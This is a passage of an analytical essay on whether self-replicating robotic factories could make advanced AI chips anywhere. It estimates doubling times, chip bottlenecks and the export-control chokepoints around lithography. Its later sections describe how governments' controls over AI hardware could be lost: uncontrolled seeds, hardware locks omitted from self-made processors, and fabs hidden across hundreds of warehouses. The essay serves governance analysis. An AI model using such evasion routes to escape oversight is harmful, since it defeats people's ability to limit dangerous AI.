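For large N the sum is close to ln N + 0.58, so the number of factories multiplies by about 2.7 each year and doubles roughly every eight months. Output reaches 1.2 million tonnes a year after ten years, against 51,200 under the first law, and 3.7 billion after 18 years, against 13 million. Freitas and Zachary's figures for the cooperative case are about 1 million and more than 4 billion, which fit P = 100N but are far from what the printed formula gives. They say the larger figure is roughly the yearly output of all human industry.

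Cooperation speeds up growth because new machines start helping sooner, but it can't shorten steps that must be done one after another. Under the law, 1,000 factories must produce another about every nine hours, while a leading-edge wafer takes about three months to make. The factories could keep up by starting wafers about three months before they are needed. Because the industry grows by 28 per cent in that time, its fabs would always have to start 28 per cent more wafers than current construction needed.

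Space may also limit growth. Freitas and Zachary cite a geometrical argument that square units packed side by side can double for only four generations, after which the enclosed units have no room to build and growth slows. They answer that a factory could leave routes for materials to reach its edge, or rearrange itself.

### Estimates of a one-year doubling time

The one-year copying time in the lunar design was an assumption. Forethought estimated the time from economic data, assuming today's machines and abundant AI to run them.

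Its first method compares what factories produce with what they cost. Value added is a factory's sales minus the materials and services it buys. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, all in the form of new factories, it can double in a year:

doubling time = value of capital / value added per year.

For American manufacturing in 2022, this is $5.4 trillion divided by $2.6 trillion, or about 2.1 years. (Forethought's note inverts the formula and gives both amounts in billions. Forethought must mean trillions, since American private equipment and buildings are worth about $27 trillion, and the ratio is the same either way.) Forethought then assumes that AI management would cut the time by a factor of two to four. It also expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the labour costs that the formula leaves out. The result is a year or less.

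The second method is to work out how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the robot factory is rented. A fast-growing robot population would have to build its own factories, and their cost, which companies now spread over ten years, might have to be recovered in one. Factories also take a year or two to build. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then halves it on the assumption that half of a robot's cost pays for human thinking that AI could replace.

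Forethought puts less weight on this second method and calls both uncertain. It gives the doubling time as about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Some critics replied that energy, land and raw materials would become expensive once labour was cheap. Forethought's figures include these costs at today's prices but don't account for any later rise. The first method is also weak because much of what manufacturers make is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build a factory, and because its capital figure leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers rely on.

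Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, addressed both problems in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used government tables of what 398 American industries buy from one another to calculate the fastest rate at which they could all grow if they reinvested everything. With robots and AI doing the work at present operating hours, that rate is 0.56 a year, a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.56, or about 1.2 years. Round-the-clock shifts would shorten the doubling time, but construction delays and costlier mining and energy would bring it back to 1.2 years. It would be about 2.2 years if people consumed a good part of the output. Today's economy would also need several years to shift towards machinery and metals before it could grow this fast.

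The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and older, more labour-intensive methods, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. One reader commented that machines a fifth of the normal size could double in number in about five weeks, because most processes run faster when equipment is smaller. Chipmaking would speed up much less, since a leading-edge wafer goes through the same thousand steps in a small fab.

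In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader told Binder that leading-edge chips could well be the main obstacle to doubling every year, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chip production uses a small share of the capital and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. He added that he hadn't investigated in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

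His method makes that quite likely. It assigns each industry the capital needs of its broader group, so a fab appears to need no more equipment per dollar of sales than electronics manufacturing in general. It also treats the American economy as closed, so a Dutch scanner counts as machinery that American industry could make more of. The calculation is good evidence that steel, machine tools and construction could double in about a year, but it could easily fail to show a shortage of scanners.

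People disagree even more about whether such an economy is coming at all. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the research organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this ability is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks AI systems may never have it.

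### From an empty site to a finished chip

A leading-edge fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by someone who works in the field. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* allows about two years just for a major upgrade to an existing fab. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older types of chips, reached volume production about 32 months after construction began.

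Chipmakers commonly order EUV scanners a year or more ahead. A larger scanner industry would remove the part of that wait spent queuing behind other customers, but polishing the mirrors and assembling the scanner would still take months. The first wafers then take another three months, and engineers may need several rounds of wafers before the yield is good.

Robots and AI could shorten some of these stages. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* estimates that AI could plan a fab ten times as fast and do its engineers' desk work 100 to 1,000 times as fast, but that a shortage of technicians to repair and maintain the machines would remain. Construction can go much faster than usual, as when Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder assumes that an automated economy would cut the wafer cycle from three months to one. That seems possible because wafers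 now spend much of their time waiting for machines, but a fab needs spare machines to keep queues short.

Money is less of an obstacle. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that fabs are cheap compared with what buyers pay for AI hardware, and that Nvidia could finance a whole new generation of fabs.

Forethought's first method also gives a short doubling time for a chipmaker. In 2024 TSMC's value added, approximated as operating profit plus depreciation and pay, was about $70 billion. The book value of its plant was about $100 billion, so the doubling time would be about 1.4 years. But TSMC has few competitors and can charge high prices, and about $41 billion of the $70 billion was profit. If competition held its profit to 10 per cent of the value of its plant, value added would be about $40 billion and the doubling time 2.5 years. TSMC also writes off its machines long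 before they wear out, so replacing the whole plant would cost much more than its book value. Above all, TSMC makes chips, and it can use the income from them to buy scanners only if another company can supply them.

Sales figures exaggerate growth for the same reason. TSMC's revenue rose by about 36 per cent in 2025, but it shipped only about 16 per cent more wafers. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts the whole chip market's growth at 11 per cent in constant dollars and attributes its headline growth mainly to higher prices. At 11 per cent a year, the market would double in six to seven years. Fireside Alpha's *Battle for the AI Data Center*, an investor newsletter, reports that the industry sold about as many chips in 2024 as in 2019, at prices about 50 per cent higher, though some of the increase paid for better chips. ASML shipped 42 EUV scanners in 2021 and 48 in 2025, although the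 newer ones are faster. These figures show how fast companies chose to expand, and a determined robotic industry could expand faster.

Binder's third part includes a simple formula for how delays limit growth. Let r be the value of new equipment an industry can make each year, as a fraction of the equipment it already has, and let L be the delay in years before new equipment starts work. The equipment starting work today comes from a time when the industry was smaller, so the growth rate g satisfies

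g = r × e^(−gL).

With r = 1 and no delay, this is the cooperative law of 1981. The adjusted figures for TSMC suggest that r is closer to 0.5 for chips. The formula then gives these doubling times:

| Delay | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 6 months | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |
| 3 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |

The average delay for a fab is shorter than its construction time, because the owner pays for it gradually. But the scanner and its mirrors have to be made first, and chip production has to reach a good yield afterwards. A reasonable guess for the whole sequence in today's industry is two to three years. With that delay and r = 0.5, chip output would double about every two and a half to three years.

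### When robots multiply faster than chips

Suppose the number of robots doubles every year and chip output doubles every three years. After six years, there would be 64 times as many robots but only 4 times the chip output, so chip output per robot would fall to a sixteenth of its original level. Forethought expects the growth rate of robots to double after every one to five doublings in their number, which would widen the gap.

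The shortage might not appear for years, because robots would start by using a very small share of the chip supply. The share they need grows by a factor of 2^(2t/3) after t years. If they begin with 1 per cent of all chips, they need the entire supply after about ten years. If they begin with 0.01 per cent, they need it after about twenty, when there would be a million times as many robots. From then on they could multiply only as fast as chip output grew, unless each robot used fewer chips. In practice they would run short earlier, since phones, cars and data centres also need chips.

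Better software could loosen this limit. To close the whole gap, it would have to halve the computing each robot needs every 18 months. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year, so this is plausible for the processors that run a robot's AI, especially if many robots share them in a data centre. Better software would do little to reduce the need for the dozens of small chips that control motors and read sensors, but fabs with older equipment can make those without EUV scanners. One of Binder's readers suggested that output of these coarser chips might be much easier to expand quickly.

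Robots could also speed up the chip industry itself by building its fabs and tools. Cutting the delay from three years to six months, with r still at 0.5, would shorten the doubling time from 2.9 years to 1.7. To double every year, the industry would also have to raise r to 1, so that each year it made new equipment worth as much as all the equipment it already had. Robots that only worked in fabs couldn't achieve this, because the companies that make scanners, mirrors and vacuum pumps would also have to double their output every year.

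## Whether chips could then be made anywhere, and what controls would remain

If robots could copy the companies that make scanners, mirrors and vacuum pumps, a few firms and governments would lose their power to decide who gets advanced chips. Many proposals for governing AI rely on that power. They would limit dangerous AI by controlling the hardware, based on the assumption that nobody can make it without equipment from a small group of companies.

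### The case for controlling chips

Hwang (2018) gave an early version of the argument in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. AI researchers publish openly, much of their software is free, and more people learn the skills every year, so a government would struggle to control the research, software or skills. Computing power was a better target for control because it had a "small number of actors and large, fixed production facilities".

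In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base the argument on four properties of AI chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in a large building that uses a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. The owner of a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone with a copy of a program can make more copies. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few companies can make the chips. Sastry and colleagues note that this last property strengthens the other three and could change. If chips came from hundreds of unknown sources, officials could count the ones they found but would not know how many they had missed.

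Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration with a standard index that adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares, in per cent:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, the maximum, because one supplier has the whole market. Advanced packaging scores 8,100. American competition authorities treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A second scanner maker with half the market would cut the lithography score to 5,000, and six equal makers would cut it to 1,667. But a self-replicating industry might leave the score unchanged, because the scanners it built for its own fabs would never be sold.

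Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls today's concentration of chipmaking a "governance asset". *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including a new way of making AI chips that doesn't need giant fabs. Barnett considers this speculative and unlikely soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A robotic industry could have the same effect by copying existing processes, which would avoid much of that delay.

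### Export controls on chipmaking tools

Lithography is the clearest example of a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny others access. The Dutch government has kept EUV lithography scanners out of China since 2019, at the United States' request. In October 2022 the United States restricted many other tools for making advanced chips, and it also limits components and repairs. Japan has required export licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*.

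McGuire told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that five companies hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. McGuire, who helped to design the American controls, considers them effective but full of gaps. For instance, Dutch and Japanese companies can still service most machines in China's advanced fabs, and he thinks China probably couldn't keep its immersion scanners running without ASML's help. He also estimated that a fab with only Chinese equipment could make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which date from 2004. China has since begun making its own immersion scanners, so that estimate may already be out of date.

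A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would close some of the gaps. It would ban sales of immersion scanners to anyone in China and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, after which Washington would extend its own rules to their companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The bill would also require government agencies to identify every key chokepoint tool and fab within 90 days and repeat the review each year for five years (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported on 5 December that lawmakers were trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill before the holiday recess.

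*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise", though the outlet is Chinese state media and has its own reasons to publicise the quarrel. ASML's finance chief said the bill would speed up China's development of competing tools, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). ASML has a financial interest in opposing the bill, since it expects about 20 per cent of this year's sales to come from China. Its argument deserves attention, however, because a country without access to the existing supply chain has the strongest reason to build another.

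Today's control over chips is already weaker than the market shares suggest, because governments also trade these controls away. In July 2025 the United States dropped its licence requirement for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip to China (the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) discusses the legal basis). Eleven months later, his administration tightened the rules elsewhere by requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

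### Three meanings of "anywhere"

People who say robots could make chips anywhere may mean that a second complete supply chain could exist, that someone could set one up at any site, or that anyone could set one up. Evidence for one of these claims often gives little support to the others.

There is a good case that a second supply chain could be built. ASML has a monopoly because EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and nothing in physics prevents another company from doing the same. China has already copied a large part of the chain under export controls. But a second chain could still have a single owner and occupy a whole country, so it would not necessarily make chips available to everyone.

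### What a site has to provide

A fab could generate its own electricity. TSMC uses roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours per wafer, averaged over old and new processes. If a leading-edge wafer takes 3,000, a fab with one EUV scanner, making 90,000 wafers a year, would draw about 31 megawatts. In a sunny place, solar panels average about 40 watts per square metre over day and night, so less than a square kilometre of panels, with batteries, would be enough.

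At 8,000 litres per wafer, the same fab would use about 2 million litres of water a day. Desalinating that much seawater takes around 300 kilowatts, or 1 per cent of the fab's power. Inland fabs can recycle most of their water, and TSMC runs one in the Arizona desert. Filters can provide clean air in any climate. Fabs also need steady ground, but this doesn't rule out earthquake zones. Taiwan has frequent earthquakes and makes most of the world's leading-edge chips.

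Transport matters most at the start. According to McGuire, one EUV scanner takes three Boeing 747s to ship, so a site that receives its first machines from outside needs a good runway or port, and roads that can carry heavy loads. Later, a local supply chain could build its own scanners, and the main traffic would be raw materials.

Ores are the biggest problem for a complete chain. By Freitas and Zachary's formula, making 1 kilogram of a product that is 1 per cent copper takes about 2 kilograms of ore containing 0.5 per cent copper. Ordinary rock contains only around 50 parts per million, so the same product would take about 215 kilograms of rock, and the copper would be much harder to extract. No single place on Earth has good ores of all the elements that a modern fab and its suppliers use. A complete chain would therefore need many sites, some purchased metals, or the capacity to process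 enormous amounts of poor rock.

Some elements are scarce because of how companies refine them rather than where they occur. China produces nearly all gallium, and Akimitsu gives it a concentration score near the maximum. Yet gallium is about as common in the Earth's crust as lead, and refiners extract it from the same ore as aluminium. Other countries could produce it if they were willing to pay for the equipment.

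Chips also need so little of some elements that an owner could stockpile them. A film of hafnium oxide 2 nanometres thick over a whole wafer weighs about 1.4 milligrams. Making 90,000 wafers a year would take about 125 grams, or just over a kilogram if the machines wasted nine-tenths of the material, so a small storeroom could hold enough for decades.

A company with enough money could put a fab almost anywhere on Earth. A complete supply chain needs much more land and a wide range of minerals, so it could start from any site only if it could trade for what the site lacks or spread to other places.

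### Who could get a seed

Whether anyone could set up a chain depends on who could obtain the machines, designs and software. A seed that included leading-edge chipmaking would weigh well over a thousand tonnes, far too much to smuggle the way traffickers smuggle AI chips. Its first owners would probably be governments or very large companies. They would have a commercial reason not to sell it, because a buyer could make more seeds and compete with them. Forethought warns that if such an industry grew quickly, the leading nation could gain a decisive economic and military advantage. In that case, self-replication would make control of chips even more concentrated than it is today.

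Designs and software are much easier to copy. Barnett puts the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) of the top openly available models at about 1 terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. The AI that ran a robotic factory might be no larger, and a thief could take the factory's blueprints at the same time. Sastry and colleagues cite the American government's failure to restrict an encryption algorithm in the 1970s as an example of how hard such information is to contain.

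Until now, copied designs have been of limited use without experienced people. For example, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold Libya designs and parts for uranium centrifuges, but Libya had produced no enriched uranium by the time it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. Robots could remove this barrier, because a skill such as polishing a mirror would be recorded in a file that could be stolen along with the designs.

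How far chipmaking could spread depends on how specialised a seed has to be. If it must contain a scanner and mirror-measuring instruments, governments could control a short list of items. If a warehouse of capable robots could eventually build a scanner, starting with ordinary machine tools and a set of digital files, every such warehouse would be a potential seed. Governments would then have to control robots and tools that companies all over the world buy for other purposes.

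### Control under each outcome

The table shows how much control would remain if a robotic industry imported its chips, made simple ones, or had a complete chain of its own.

| Outcome | Who could deny advanced chips | What they could limit | How others could detect production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips imported | Today's chipmakers, toolmakers and their governments | The industry's growth and its AI | Sales and shipping records |
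| Simple chips made locally | The same companies and governments | Its AI, but not its ordinary machines | Sales records for advanced chips; high power use if simple chips replaced them |
| Complete local chain | The owner of the chain and its government | Other people's access to seeds, until an uncontrolled copy existed | Satellites, power use, informants |

If self-replicating factories imported their chips, governments would have more power than they have now, because the same few suppliers would control the growth of robots as well as AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips, so inspectors could plausibly watch all of them.

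With simple chips, the industry could keep its pumps and furnaces running through an embargo, but its AI would need roughly 225 times as much power as it would on Nvidia's B200. This power requirement would fall as AI software improved. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, five years of progress would offset the 225-fold disadvantage, since 3⁵ is 243. Owners of better chips would benefit from the same progress and stay ahead, but simple chips would eventually be good enough to reach a particular dangerous ability that a government was trying to keep from everyone.

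If the whole supply chain for making chips were local, today's suppliers would have no say in whether chips were made there. The remaining controls would depend on whether anyone had control over the chain's owner, and on how the first such chain came about.

### The first copy and later copies

The first robotic chip industry has to be built with today's supply chain. Its builders must buy scanners from ASML, take over existing factories, or develop replacements using tools from today's companies. Even China's secret EUV prototype used parts from old ASML machines. Current export controls therefore apply to the first robotic fabs as much as to any others, and could delay them for years.

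The second copy's scanners would come from the first copy's workshops, so a government could not block them by telling ASML to refuse an order. The ban on servicing would stop working too, because an industry that can build a scanner can also repair one.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that presumes approval for sales of AI chips between member countries, but not for sales of the equipment that makes them. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, whereas a country could join the treaty, use purchased equipment to build its own supply chain, and then withdraw. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a seed, which can make new fabs as well as new chips. If chip output doubled every three years, one uncontrolled copy would become 32 within 15 years.

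People who expect control to survive would apply it to the seed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a register of the critical tools and components for making advanced chips, so that regulators could trace them through the supply chain. Governments could extend the register to seeds and require a record of every machine each seed makes. Barnett would let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries that are likely to accept inspection later, and governments could also apply that rule to seeds. The first robotic chip industry would probably develop in a country that already has much of the supply chain, which would give that country's government a chance to set the conditions.

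Accounting for machines would get harder as the industry grew. Secretly building a 1,000-tonne seed in an industry that makes 10,000 tonnes of machinery a year would mean diverting a tenth of its output, which inspectors would surely notice. In an industry that makes a million tonnes a year, the same seed would be only 0.1 per cent of output, which could easily pass for scrap or a counting error.

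*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares restrictions on advanced lithography with those on uranium enrichment, while calling the parallel imperfect. Self-replication would weaken the parallel further, because a centrifuge can't build more centrifuges. The owner of an uncontrolled seed could supply copies to any number of others, and tightening export rules wouldn't undo that. Barnett rates losing track of new chip production as difficult to reverse, one level below almost impossible. That seems about right for factories, since a government that finds one can close it or, in the extreme, bomb it. Stolen files would be harder to contain because they can be in thousands of places at once.

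### Locks and withheld parts

Designers could also build limits into the machines, and Freitas and Merkle describe two ways to do this. In a broadcast architecture, the replicating machines lack complete instructions and act on signals from outside, so they stop when the signals stop. In a vitamin architecture, they need a part or material that only an outside supplier has. Freitas and Merkle explain that both designs are safe because someone can physically separate the machines from something they need.

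*Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing* describes a computer simulation, JohnnyVon 2.0, in which four types of small machine drift about, join into strands and copy those strands. The strands can't make the machines they consist of, so copying ends when no free machines remain, even though the simulation has no rule for stopping it.

Chips would suit this role well, since stockpiling them would help an exponentially growing industry very little. If its supplier cuts it off, an industry that wants to double k more times needs a reserve of

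(2ᵏ − 1) × the chips it already has in use.

To double five more times, a self-replicating factory that imports its chips would need 31 times as many chips as all its existing machines contain. An embargo would therefore stop its growth fairly soon, although those machines would keep working until their chips failed.

Importing chips, the cheapest plan for a young industry, is thus also the easiest to control. An industry that learned to make chips would escape this limit, unless its designers deliberately kept it dependent on some other import, as Ellery would by sending salt to his lunar factory. On Earth, that import might be EUV mirrors. But owners who wanted independence would have a strong reason to learn to make the mirrors, and an industry that could already build the rest of a scanner would have most of the equipment and skill required. A vitamin part works as a control only while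 it is well beyond the industry's abilities, and those abilities would keep growing.

Broadcast control has a similar weakness. Forethought suggests that self-replicating machines might wait for instructions from an AI system, so whoever controlled that system would control the whole industry. A manufacturer could enforce this with a lock in each robot's processor, but an industry that made its own processors could leave the lock out of later ones. Locks are therefore most reliable when the industry still gets its chips from outside.

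### Finding a hidden fab

If locks failed, governments would have to find the plants. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing an international AI agreement. Six include satellite surveillance and five include power monitoring. The paper points out that the proposals don't assess whether these methods would keep working as more actors became able to break the agreement.

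A fab as large as Terafab would be impossible to hide. Small fabs could fit in ordinary warehouses, but the electron beams Fab2 relies on are so slow that matching one EUV scanner would take more than 40,000 of them. That rules the idea out for a normal company, but a self-replicating industry might be able to build that many and could put 100 in each of 400 warehouses. Satellites would also be less useful for finding fabs in an economy where robots were building new factories everywhere, since a fab would be one large building among many.

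The chips may be easier to find than the fab. The plant with one EUV scanner would draw no more power than many ordinary factories. Each year it could supply the logic chips for 1.8 million B200s, which would take 1.8 gigawatts to run, nearly 60 times what the plant draws. To train a very large AI model, an owner would have to gather many B200s in data centres, which inspectors could look for from above. If the chips went into robots instead, at one B200 for every two robots, inspectors would have no data centre to find.
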